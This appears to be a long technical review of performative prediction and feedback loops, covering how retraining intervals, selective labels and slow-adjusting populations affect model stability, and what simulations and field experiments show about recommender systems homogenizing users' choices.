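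Both rates assume unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly, so they don't account for the loss of words in the earlier example. They also assume that human text doesn't change in response to the model. If people begin to write like their chatbots, fresh text is no longer a fixed reference. The rates apply only to models that learn to reproduce text. Reinforcement learning on users' reactions can move a model away from human text even when fresh text is plentiful.

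### Too few records in each round

Real operators train on samples, and sampling errors pass through the feedback loop like any other error. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, worked out what happens when each round supplies the same number of new records, N, and the operator trains only on those. The model approaches the stable one but never reaches it. For a single prediction with feedback strength b, the average squared distance levels off at

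variance of the outcome ÷ (N × (1 − b²)).

Without feedback, this would be the ordinary sampling error of one training run. With b = 0.9, it is about five times larger, because each model keeps most of the previous model's error and adds its own.

If records arrive at a steady rate, a shorter retraining interval means fewer records per round and so, by this formula, a larger typical error. Suppose a clip gets 9,000 views a month and watch times have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. With b = 0.9 and monthly retraining, the prediction typically stays within about 4 seconds of the stable value. With retraining every five hours, each round has only about 62 views, and the typical error is 53 seconds. The faster schedule gets close to the stable model within days, but then varies around it twelve times as widely.

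Kabra and Patel suggest that the operator either collect more records in each successive round or add an increasing penalty for differences between each new model and the previous one. Either remedy removes the error in the long run, but the growing penalty also makes the model less and less able to follow outside drift, which was the main reason to retrain often.

### Outcomes that nobody records

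A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to them. Such data have *selective labels*, because the model's decisions determine which outcomes the operator sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that selective labels can make retraining fail even when the model doesn't influence anyone's behaviour.

In their example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten belong to one group and the rest to another, and the model has a single parameter, which raises the smaller group's score and lowers the larger group's by the same amount. The best permitted value is zero, at which the bank accepts everyone. But if the first model gives the smaller group even a slight advantage, the bank lends only to that group and sees all of its borrowers repay. One round of retraining on that data then raises the advantage to its maximum, as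 far as possible from the best value. Nine-tenths of the applicants now get no loan, so the bank will never observe that they would have repaid.

More rounds don't help, since every round has the same gap. The whole history of data may also be of little use to a bank, though it fixes the problem in the school example. The researchers simulated a lender that retrained 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round. A method that reused data from previous deployments ended up almost exactly where training on accepted applicants alone did.

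Valdrighi and colleagues got closer to the stable model by assuming a plausible range of repayment rates for rejected applicants and training against the worst case within it. To set the range, the bank must know how much repayment rates can differ between similar applicants, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone. They estimated this in a separate test by accepting a small number of applicants at random. A bank that did the same would lose some money on bad loans, but it would see whether applicants its model would have rejected repay.

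### A stable model can be a bad one

Even when people respond mildly, the data are complete and retraining settles, the resulting model may be much less accurate than another the operator could have deployed. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is strongly convex. Kabra and Patel show how far apart they can be when those conditions don't hold.

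In their example, a higher prediction raises both the average outcome and its spread. Suppose a clip's average watch time is 2 minutes plus half the prediction, and its standard deviation is 1 minute plus half the prediction. Retraining settles at 4 minutes, which is correct on average, with a mean squared error of 9. A model that predicted 1 minute would be wrong on average, because people would watch for 2.5 minutes, but its mean squared error would be only 4.5, because a clip with less promotion gets more uniform viewing. Retraining can't reveal this because it compares models on the data produced by the current one, and on those data 4 minutes is the best prediction.

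*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) compares stable models to echo chambers because the data that reach the operator never contradict the model. An operator who checks predictions against outcomes will find nothing wrong.

Aiming for the optimal model instead has its own danger. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error after deployment. *Learning* means fitting people as they are, and *steering* means changing them so that they are easier to predict. To show the difference, we can adapt Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example to two equal groups of students, of whom 70% and 30% would graduate if nobody made predictions. Suppose that every ten points a prediction lies above or below 50% raises or lowers the graduation rate by two points. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and both predictions come true. The optimal model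 predicts 83% and 17%, and the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its predictions are exaggerated, but its mean squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because it has pushed the two groups further apart and made each student's result easier to predict. As a result, the weaker group's graduation rate is seven points lower than it would have been with no model.

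## Does waiting longer between updates calm the loop?

Waiting longer between deployments calms some feedback loops and destabilises others. A longer interval gives the operator more records to train on, which helps most when the model strongly influences its own data. It also gives people more time to adjust to each model. Deploying less often slows the growth of feedback from self-fulfilling predictions, but a long wait can cause growing swings when predictions are self-defeating, because each overcorrection takes full effect before the next model can correct it.

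### Deploying after every record or after many

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules for a model that learns from one record at a time. Under *greedy deployment*, the operator adjusts the parameters after each record and deploys the result immediately. Under *lazy deployment*, the operator makes many adjustments and deploys only the final parameters. The paper's running example is an app that predicts how long a drive will take in sun or rain. A greedy app changes its forecast after every trip, while a lazy one records several days of traffic in both kinds of weather before changing its forecast.

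Between deployments, all of a lazy operator's records come from people responding to the same model, so training can approach the best fit to that behaviour. Lazy deployment therefore approximates the repeated retraining in the previous section. A greedy operator deploys after each noisy training step, so people's behaviour changes slightly before the next one.

Both schedules converge to the stable model under the same condition as repeated retraining. Under greedy deployment, the squared distance from the stable model falls in inverse proportion to the number of deployments, but strong feedback slows convergence. For squared error, guaranteeing a given accuracy takes four times as many deployments at a sensitivity of 0.5 as with no feedback, and 100 times as many at 0.9.

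A lazy operator collects more records before each successive deployment. The number collected before deployment k grows as k^α, where the operator chooses α. The waits grow as 1, 2, 3 with α = 1 and as 1, 4, 9 with α = 2. The table shows how the requirements grow if the operator wants the squared distance 100 times smaller.

| Schedule | Deployments | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |
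| Lazy, α = 1 | 100 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 10 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 3 times as many | About 300 times as many |

A lazy schedule with steeply growing waits saves many deployments but needs a moderate number of extra records, while one with α = 1 saves no deployments. This comparison uses growth rates from upper bounds, so it doesn't show which schedule is ahead at any given moment. Lazy deployment also recovers faster from a bad first model, because each deployment removes a roughly constant share of the initial error.

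Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then simulated a model estimating an average that depends on the model's own estimate. Each outcome was 10 plus the feedback strength times the estimate, with a little noise. Greedy deployment got closer to the stable value when feedback was weak, and lazy deployment got closer when feedback was strong. Over 50,000 updates, a lazy schedule with α = 1 deploys about 316 models, while the greedy one deploys 50,000. The starting point may explain part of the lazy schedule's advantage under strong feedback. Every run began at 10, and the stable value is 12.5 at a feedback strength of 0.2 and 100 at 0.9, so the estimate had to move 36 times as far at the higher strength.

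The same pattern appeared in Perdomo and colleagues' simulated bank. Greedy deployment did better at a tenth of the sensitivity limit, but lazy deployment did much better at 10,000 times the limit, where neither schedule has a guarantee. Lazy deployment improved further as α increased.

In both simulations, people respond fully and instantly to every deployment, so the benefit of waiting comes entirely from the extra records. The results therefore don't show that people need time to adjust. A video app that logs millions of views an hour can get most of that benefit while still deploying every hour, but a hospital that sees ten relevant patients a week has to wait longer between updates.

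For this kind of step-by-step training, Farina and Perdomo's proof that a random mixture of past models becomes stable covers only greedy deployment. They leave open whether a lazy version would also become stable, and whether it would need fewer deployments.

### Populations that take time to respond

People rarely adjust to a new model all at once. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a *transition map*,

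d′ = Tr(d; θ),

which gives the next state of the population, d′, from its current state d and the deployed model θ. A loan applicant who is paying off debts to please the bank's model can get only so far in a month, and starts the next month from there.

With this memory, a loop that would otherwise settle can diverge. Suppose the outcome is 1 + 0.6 × the last outcome + 0.6 × the prediction. A retrained model predicts the last outcome, so the next outcome is 1 + 1.2 × the prediction. Starting from 1, the predictions rise to 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing. Without the memory term, they would settle at 2.5. For squared error, Brown and colleagues' condition for convergence limits sensitivity to one half, compared with 1 for a population without memory.

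Waiting longer doesn't stabilize the loop in this example. If the operator kept each model until the outcome stopped changing, the outcome would settle at (1 + 0.6 × prediction) ÷ 0.4. Each retraining would then multiply the error by 1.5, compared with 1.2 if the operator retrained every round, although the retrainings would be further apart.

When the condition holds, Brown and colleagues compare immediate retraining, which happens every round, with *delayed retraining*, in which the operator keeps redeploying the same model until behaviour has nearly settled. Immediate retraining needs fewer rounds. If the operator wants twice as many correct digits, the number of rounds in the paper's guarantee doubles with immediate retraining and quadruples with delayed retraining. A model fitted to partly adjusted behaviour is imperfect, but it is usually better than the old one, and the operator gets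 it sooner.

They also studied a population whose groups receive information at different speeds. One group responds to the current model, the next to the previous model, and so on. With three groups, a delayed operator retrains every third round, once the slowest group has caught up. In a credit simulation with 18,357 people in each group, they ran both methods for 300 rounds, so the operator that retrained every round did so 300 times and the delayed operator 100 times.

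| Measure | Retraining every round | Retraining every third round |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to converge | Fewer at every response strength they tried | More |
| Retrainings to converge | More at the two weaker strengths | Fewer at the two weaker strengths |
| Accuracy at the strongest response | Rose faster | Rose much more slowly |

Delayed retraining makes sense when each new model is expensive, and immediate retraining when the operator needs to adapt quickly. At the two weaker strengths, the choice made little difference to accuracy because both methods produced accurate models long before the parameters stopped changing.

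Brown and colleagues expected the delay to be fairer to slow groups, because it would let everyone catch up before the rules changed again. The simulation gave little support for this. Over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited.

An operator waiting for behaviour to settle must also know how long that takes. A bank could have to wait years, using an outdated model throughout. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when the population responds slowly and the operator can learn only from real deployments.

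### One loop in calendar time

In each round of Brown and colleagues' *geometric decay* case, the population closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its current behaviour and its full response to the model. This makes it possible to compare intervals in days rather than rounds. The following illustration builds on that case with invented numbers.

Suppose behaviour moves towards s + bθ, where θ is the deployed prediction, b is the feedback strength and s is the part the model doesn't affect. Over a retraining interval T, the gap between behaviour and s + bθ shrinks to e^(−T/τ) of its starting size, where the response time τ is the time people take to close 63% of the gap. At the end of each interval, the operator deploys a new model that predicts current behaviour exactly.

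The stable prediction is s ÷ (1 − b). Each round multiplies the model's deviation from it by

m = 1 − (1 − e^(−T/τ))(1 − b).

The derivation starts with a prediction and behaviour that are both 1 unit above the stable value. The full response to that prediction would put behaviour b units above the stable value, so behaviour has 1 − b units to move. It covers a fraction 1 − e^(−T/τ) of that distance before the operator retrains, and m is its distance above the stable value at that point.

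The loop settles if m lies between −1 and 1. When the interval is much longer than the response time, m is close to b, as in the recursion Hardt analyses. When the interval is very short, m is close to 1 because people have barely moved by the next update, but many more rounds fit into the same period. The table compares intervals over a period of ten response times. The deviation starts at 1, and the table ignores its sign.

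| Feedback strength | T = 0.1τ | T = τ | T = 2τ | T = 5τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 104 | 16 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| −0.5 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| −2 | Under 0.001 | 0.33 | 10 | 3.9 |

When the feedback strength b is between −1 and 1, the loop settles at any retraining interval. At b = 0.9, waiting longer between updates slows the settling without making the loop any safer. Over ten response times, frequent retraining removes about three-fifths of the deviation, while retraining every five response times removes about a fifth.

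With b = −2, the loop settles only if the retraining interval is shorter than about 1.1 response times. The side road from the first section saves drivers 12 minutes if no app recommends it. If every minute of predicted saving attracts enough traffic to remove two minutes, the stable prediction is 4 minutes. If the app predicts 5 and retrains once a day, long after drivers have adjusted, its next predictions are 2, 8 and −4, the last of which means that the side road is slower than the main one. If drivers have a response time of two hours and the app retrains every 12 minutes, the predictions after 5 are 4.7, 4.5 and 4.4, because the app corrects each prediction before most drivers have responded to it. With that response time, the app has to retrain at least every 2 hours and 12 minutes to avoid growing swings.

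Among intervals too long for stability, the swings grow fastest in calendar time at about two response times, rather than at the longest interval. At five response times, each retraining nearly doubles the error, but only two retrainings occur in the period.

The limit depends on which records the operator uses. It rises from 1.1 response times to about 3.8 if the new model predicts average behaviour over the whole interval rather than behaviour at the end, because the early records, from before most people had adjusted, dampen the correction. Intervals beyond that limit still cause growing swings.

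With b = 1.5, the deviation grows whatever the retraining interval, and waiting longer only slows the growth. If viewers take a month to adjust, retraining every three days multiplies a deviation by about 104 over ten months, while retraining every five months multiplies it by 2.2. The slower schedule gives the operator much more time to notice the problem but doesn't fix it.

Frequent retraining can also do only limited damage when the population responds slowly. Even if the operator retrained continuously, the deviation would grow about 148-fold over ten response times, not much more than at T = 0.1τ. In the previous section, where viewers responded fully within each interval, the predicted watch time for the clip with a feedback strength of 1.2 reached 10.4 minutes in 20 hours with five-hourly deployments and in four months with monthly ones. If viewers instead have a response time of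 a month, reaching 10.4 minutes takes about 110 days with five-hourly deployments and just over six months with monthly ones, so deploying 144 times as often makes the exaggeration grow less than twice as fast.

The illustration has one feedback strength, one response time and no sampling noise. In a real population, some people react within minutes and others take years, so the same retraining interval can be long for some and short for others.

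### When people anticipate the next model

The discussion so far assumes that people react to whichever model is live. If the operator retrains much faster than people adapt, they may do better to plan for how the model will react to them. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) use the example of a spam filter in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* If the filter stays the same for months, spammers write whatever gets past it. If the operator retrains it every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, most of the week's clicks depend on how the retrained filter treats the new emails, so a clever spammer writes them with the retrained filter in mind.

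Zrnic and colleagues cite earlier research on ride-share drivers who coordinate to log off together. The platform's pricing algorithm raises fares when few drivers are available, so the drivers wait for the fare to go up and then log back on. They can do this only because the algorithm reacts quickly.

Fast retraining can nevertheless be better for both the operator and the people being scored. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, people can raise their features by up to 2 units to get a higher score. If the operator retrains slowly, people use all 2 units, and the operator does best to give the features only a fifth of their true weight. If the operator retrains quickly, people do best to stop at 1 unit, because going further would reduce the features' weight in the next model, and the features keep half their true weight. With a true weight of 1, the operator's avoidable error falls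 from 0.4 to 0.25, and people's average gain in score rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

That result depends on people acting together. Zrnic and colleagues model the population as choosing one joint action and learning from its results. A single spammer who holds back has almost no effect on the next filter, so people who can't coordinate may each still game the system as much as they can.

Learning can stabilise when the operator and the population adapt at very different speeds, which *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* calls "separating the timescales". Zrnic and colleagues prove convergence when the operator updates either sufficiently faster or sufficiently slower than the population adapts, but the two cases require different training methods. A fast operator can use ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. The slow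 operator in their proof deliberately deploys slightly altered models and measures how the population responds to each. Their result therefore doesn't cover an operator that simply retrains less often, like the navigation app that retrains once a day.

### Outside drift while the operator waits

A longer interval also lets the rest of the world move further before the model catches up. Lee and Zrnic combine the two kinds of drift in one model, which they call *partially performative prediction*. In round t, the data come from

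(1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where D(θ) is the part that responds to the deployed model, Pₜ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and αₜ is the outside part's share. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the lazy schedule.)

Lee and Zrnic measure how well retraining follows the moving stable model by *regret*, the total extra error compared with having deployed each round's stable model. For repeated retraining, they prove that

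regret ≤ L ÷ (1 − γ) × (initial distance + total movement of the stable model).

L is the maximum rate at which the error rises as the model moves away from the stable one. γ, which must be below 1, is the largest fraction of the model's distance from the stable model that can remain after one retraining. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the bound five times larger, so strong feedback also means that outside drift can cause more error.

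The bound is stated in terms of rounds, but it can also be used to compare retraining intervals. Suppose the stable model moves steadily in one direction, as it might if a shop's customers gradually grew older. Its total movement over a year is the same whether the operator retrains weekly or monthly. But each monthly model stays live about four times as long as a weekly one, so the bound on extra error over the year is about four times as high. If outside conditions instead jump at random every day, each additional round adds another jump to the total movement, which cancels the benefit of the shorter interval.

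Greedy deployment has a weaker guarantee under drift than lazy deployment. Lee and Zrnic's proof that its average regret shrinks requires the stable model to move less and less over time, and they don't know whether greedy deployment is actually worse or the proof is just loose. A possible cause is the difference in step sizes. The greedy method's steps keep shrinking, so after thousands of deployments it can barely follow the stable model as it moves, while the lazy method starts again with large steps after every deployment.

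For their main experiment, Lee and Zrnic simulated a population from the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. Some people adjusted features such as spending and payment history to improve their scores, while an outside group ignored the model. The researchers varied how quickly the outside group's share shrank over up to 2,000 rounds.

People in the outside group ignored the model. When their average features jumped to random values each round, retraining did best if the group shrank quickly. When those averages stayed fixed, retraining did best if the group made up the whole population throughout. People who ignore the model therefore steady the loop only if they aren't changing for other reasons. The experiment varied the mix of people rather than the retraining interval, and the simulated feedback was weak, so it can't show how long an operator should wait when feedback is strong.

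The calendar-time illustration gives a rough answer, because an outside change creates a new deviation. If s rises by 1 minute and b is 0.9, the stable prediction rises by 10 minutes. After ten response times, a model retrained every 0.1τ is still 3.8 minutes short of the new stable prediction, and one retrained every 5τ is 8.1 minutes short. For any positive feedback strength below 1, a shorter interval is better as long as each round supplies enough records.

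With b = −2, the same change moves the stable prediction by only 20 seconds. An operator that retrains within the limit soon reaches the new stable prediction, but if it waits longer, its predictions swing around that value by growing amounts. The operator therefore has to retrain quickly even if outside drift is slow.

With b = 1.5, any outside change sets off runaway growth, even in a model that had been exactly at its stable value. A longer interval slows the growth but leaves the model out of date for longer. No interval avoids both problems, so the operator has to weaken the feedback, for instance with the previous section's penalty on large predictions.

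## What has repeated retraining done in recommender systems?

In most simulations, repeated retraining makes people's choices more alike and concentrates them on fewer items. It is less certain that the feedback loop causes this, because a later test in the same simulated world as the best-known study found the opposite. The studies also offer little help in choosing between hourly and weekly retraining, because they either compare one training with many or retrain at a single fixed interval.

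### How recommendations contaminate the record

Whether a viewer taps on a clip depends both on what they like and on what the app showed them. If an operator models behaviour from records of these taps without accounting for the recommendations, the result is a problem that Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call *algorithmic confounding* in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

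Suppose two equally good clips each get taps from one in ten of the people who see them. The deployed model shows the first clip to 900 viewers and the second to 100, so the log records 90 taps on the first and 10 on the second. A new model fitted to the number of taps will rank the first clip far higher and show it to even more people. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that the deployed system partly creates the popularity it records. Dividing taps by showings would fix this example, but it can't help with a clip the model never shows.

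Tests on the same log also overstate how good the new model is. Operators often hide part of the log and check whether a model can predict it. Here, nine in ten of the hidden taps are on the first clip, so a model that favours that clip scores 90% and one that favours the second scores 10%, although viewers would be equally happy with either. Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour models similar to the one that was live when the operator collected the data. They suspect that public research data have this problem too. The film site MovieLens recommends films by *collaborative filtering*, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar histories, so tests on its data probably overstate how good new collaborative filters are.

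Retraining on data shaped by a recommender's own suggestions can make different people look alike. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) give the example of a film site with two users, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. If the site recommends a drama to both, both rate it highly, and the retrained model recommends more drama. The site never collects data on horror or science fiction, so its estimates of the two users' tastes remain identical to each other.

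### Training once and training at every step

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never change, with ten new items arriving at each step. Each user picks one item per step and never picks the same item twice. The choice depends on how much the user expects to enjoy an item and how high it appears in their list. A user will choose the item in tenth place over the one in first place only if they expect to enjoy it about six times as much.

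The researchers compared six ways of ordering the list:

- popularity, which gives everyone the same ranking
- content filtering, which matches an item's attributes to a user's profile
- matrix factorization, a kind of collaborative filtering that describes each user and item with a short list of numbers
- social filtering, which relies on the choices of a user's friends
- random order
- ideal order, based on each user's true enjoyment

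Each method ran on two schedules of 100 steps. In the first, users saw random new items for 50 steps, then the model trained once and made recommendations for the other 50. In the second, the random period lasted ten steps, and the model retrained on all the choices so far at each of the remaining 90 steps. The researchers averaged the results over ten simulated communities, each generated from a different random seed.

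To measure *homogenization*, they paired each user with the one the model rated most similar. For each pair, they divided the number of items both users had chosen by the number at least one had chosen, then compared the result with the same pair's result under ideal recommendations. For example, if two viewers have each watched ten clips and five are the same, they share five of 15 clips, or a third.

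After a single training, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level seen under ideal recommendations. With retraining at every step, every method except random order made choices more alike than that, and the excess grew with each round. When users were paired at random instead, popularity ranking made their choices most alike and content filtering least, though still more alike than under ideal recommendations.

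The extra similarity brought no matching gain in utility (how much users enjoyed what they chose). The users who lost the most utility compared with ideal recommendations were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because a model that describes everyone with a few numbers represents unusual tastes badly. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, likewise found that the feedback loop generally affected users in a minority group more strongly.

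Matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users about equally, but matrix factorization concentrated their choices on fewer items. Measuring homogenization therefore doesn't show how unequally users spread their choices over the catalogue.

The two schedules differ in more than how many times the models were trained. The repeatedly trained models started with a fifth as much uncontaminated data and influenced users for 90 steps instead of 50. The model trained once could recommend only items from the random period. Since nobody picks an item twice, users gradually ran out of its best suggestions, which may be why the similarity faded.

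*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran 400 trials of each method on each schedule. It found the same pattern, with much stronger homogenization under repeated training, which makes a programming error or a chance result unlikely. But it used the same two schedules, so the replication can't separate the effect of retraining from the other differences between them.

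*Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems* (Chong and Abeliuk, 2020) made a similar comparison using real ratings of jokes. Each of about 4,000 new users rated ten jokes and then received one recommendation. The system either kept its original data from 500 users or added the new ratings after every 100 recommendations. Recommendations were spread most unequally when the system recommended by popularity and was retrained. People had rated the jokes years before, so a recommendation could affect which ratings entered the training data but not people's opinions of the jokes.

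### More variety for each person, less for everyone together

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from real purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers in 1,561 product categories. Each simulated shopper bought as many products each day as the real customer did, but the simulation decided which ones. The *adoption rate* is the share of purchases that shoppers pick from the recommender's list of 20 products. They chose the rest from a mixture of best sellers, past purchases and unfamiliar products. The recommender retrained every month for two simulated years, using the latest months of purchases.

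At higher adoption rates, each shopper's purchases were more diverse, but with most algorithms all shoppers' combined purchases were less diverse. To see how both can happen, suppose Ann buys nine packets of tea and one book, and Ben buys nine bars of soap and one lamp. After following a recommender's suggestions, each instead buys five bags of coffee and five jars of vitamins. Each person's purchases are now split more evenly, but the shop sells two products instead of four.

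Barlacchi and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when a few products account for nearly all of them. In the example, the individual coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0, while the coefficient for the shop's six products rises from 0.6 to 0.67.

The size of the effect depended on the algorithm. The table shows the change from no adoption to full adoption for the two algorithms that differed most.

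| Measure | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Gini coefficient | Down 11% | Down 35% |
| Collective diversity | Down 28% | About the same |
| Similarity between shoppers | Up 110% | Down 33% |

LightGCN, which learns from a graph linking users to the items they bought, ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorization, was also the most accurate of the algorithms tested, so accuracy and collective diversity don't always conflict.

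The individual measure covers only products that a shopper has bought at least once, so someone who bought nothing but coffee all year would score 0, the value for perfectly even spending. A lower coefficient can therefore mean that people divide their spending more evenly among familiar products without trying anything new.

The same team revised its conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They ran eight algorithms on Amazon purchases and on listening histories from the music site Last.fm, again with monthly retraining for two years. At the end, people with higher adoption rates again mostly had more diverse consumption. But individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate. Heavy users of recommendations started with more diverse consumption, then lost diversity much as everyone else did. The 2025 result therefore holds for comparisons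 between heavy and light users at one moment, but it doesn't mean that a person's choices become more varied as the loop continues.

Collective results varied more between the datasets. On Amazon, full adoption of one algorithm raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95, while on Last.fm the changes were small. In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time, which suggests that it levels off, as in the loops that settle in the theory above.

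Individual diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed the recommender, so the recommender can't have caused that decline. Part of the cause may be that the simulated shoppers choose partly from best sellers and their own past purchases, which creates a separate feedback loop. In another simulation, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, found that people's consumption narrowed over time even without recommendations. Recommendations reduced the narrowing for each person but made different people's consumption more alike.

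### When feedback isn't the cause

Chaney and colleagues compared each recommender with an ideal one, so their measure of homogenization includes every way a recommender falls short of ideal. Krauth and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of contaminated data by running two versions of a matrix-factorization recommender, both retrained at every step. One learned from users' responses to its own recommendations, while the other still recommended its top picks but learned from responses to randomly chosen items.

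In a simulation based on MovieLens ratings, the version that learned from its own recommendations made users' lists more alike. In a rebuilt version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, it made them less alike than the version with random data did. Learning from its own recommendations therefore can't explain homogenization in that simulation, at least for matrix factorization, the only kind of model tested. Krauth and colleagues conclude that the form of the model and the amount of data can sometimes matter more than feedback.

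### Correcting the record

Krauth and colleagues also propose a correction called *causal adjustment for feedback loops*. It weights each recorded response based on the inverse of the probability that the system would make that recommendation. In the example of the two equally good clips, a viewer had a 90% chance of seeing the first and a 10% chance of seeing the second. Dividing 90 taps by 0.9 gives 100, and dividing 10 taps by 0.1 also gives 100, so the retrained model would rate the clips equally.

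In a test with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.82. It also reduced homogenization in the MovieLens simulation but increased it in the rebuilt version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation. The correction is designed to reproduce what the model would have learned from random data, and random data led to more homogenization in the rebuilt simulation. An operator who wants varied recommendations therefore can't rely on corrected data alone.

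The correction works only if every item has some chance of being shown to every user at some point. A recommender that always shows its top 20 gives everything else a probability of zero, so there are no responses to those items to weight. Very unlikely recommendations are also a problem, because one tap on an item with a probability of one in a thousand counts as a thousand taps. An operator can avoid both problems by sometimes recommending random items. In the simulations of *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022), this made recommendations more accurate and more stable.

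The basic method also assumes that a user's response to an item stays the same over time, and that one recommendation doesn't affect the response to another. Krauth and colleagues say the method can allow for changing tastes if the operator models how they change.

Frequent deployment makes record-keeping harder, because the probability of each recommendation depends on which version was live. An operator that deploys every minute has 1,440 versions a day, so the simplest solution is to store the probability with each recommendation.

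### The interval itself remains untested

Two other simulations used different retraining schedules. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) simulated 40,000 visits to a news site and retrained the recommender after every 200. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) simulated about three years of trips to food venues and retrained the recommender every week on the previous four months of visits.

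| Study | Behaviour | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues; Lucherini and colleagues | Simulated choices | Once, or at every step |
| Chong and Abeliuk | Recorded joke ratings | Never, or after every 100 recommendations |
| *Evolution of Filter Bubbles* | Simulated news reading | After every 200 visits |
| *Recommendation Feedback Loops* | Trips to food venues | Weekly |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Purchases; also music in 2026 | Monthly |

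Comparing the rows doesn't show the effect of the retraining interval, because the studies also differ in their users, items, algorithms and measures. Comparing one training with many doesn't isolate that effect either. If a model trained once homogenizes users less than one trained 90 times, the result for 45 trainings over the same period could still fall between the two or outside that range.

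In 2025, Barlacchi and colleagues wrote that retraining frequency probably affects the outcome and that they planned to study it. Their 2026 paper still used only monthly retraining. Changing the retraining interval in their simulation would alter the shoppers as well as the recommender, because the same setting controls how often the program refits its model of shoppers' independent choices. Lucherini and colleagues designed T-RECS so that researchers can let users make several choices before each retraining, which would allow a cleaner test of retraining frequency.

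A test of the retraining interval would also need several algorithms, because one retraining changes some models more than others. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, took two years of book reviews and relabelled half of the second year's books as new. They measured the hit rate, which is how often a model's top 20 included a book that the user later liked. Retraining on the second year raised the hit rate by 28 percentage points for matrix factorization and by 18 for a method that relies on similar users. One recommender could therefore change much faster than another on the same monthly schedule.

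Field experiments haven't shown how the retraining interval affects diversity. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a randomized trial in which a control group saw no recommendations and three other groups each saw a different kind. Showing customers their recently viewed items reduced the diversity of sales overall and had no effect on the diversity of each customer's purchases. The two kinds of diversity can therefore change separately in real shops, but the trial compared recommenders, not retraining schedules. Some of the freshness tests described earlier did vary the interval, but they measured accuracy.

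### Do tastes change, or only clicks?

In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' choices converge even though their tastes are fixed. Mansoury and colleagues found that the feedback loop shifted the system's representation of users' tastes, which can happen even if the tastes stay the same. To show that preferences change, researchers need evidence that people would still want different things than before if the recommender stopped influencing what they saw.

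Many simulations in which users' preferences change simply assume that change. In *Evolution of Filter Bubbles*, every article a user reads increases their liking for similar articles by a fixed amount that the researchers choose. Setting it to zero keeps preferences constant. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes other models that borrow from psychology or from research on how opinions spread. It also discusses attempts to learn preference change from data, one of which mainly tracks changes that the recommender didn't cause. None of this work establishes how quickly, if at all, a real recommender changes people's tastes.

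*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large field experiment on a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night viewing. For a week, the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep, showing them to randomly selected users between 1 and 5 a.m. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

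Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender learning from the campaign. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have enjoyed them, so it had little data to correct this mistake. The campaign supplied the data, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity content. Such a mistake can last indefinitely if the operator changes the model only when new evidence passes some threshold, because the model's own recommendations prevent that evidence from accumulating.

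On this account, the users already had a taste for celebrity videos before the campaign, but a week of exposure could also have created it. Luo and colleagues compared users who had previously seen different amounts of celebrity content, which helps to separate the two explanations, but a new taste is hard to distinguish from a newly discovered one in viewing logs. The experiment also left the retraining interval unchanged, so it can't show whether retraining less often would have delayed or prevented the effect.

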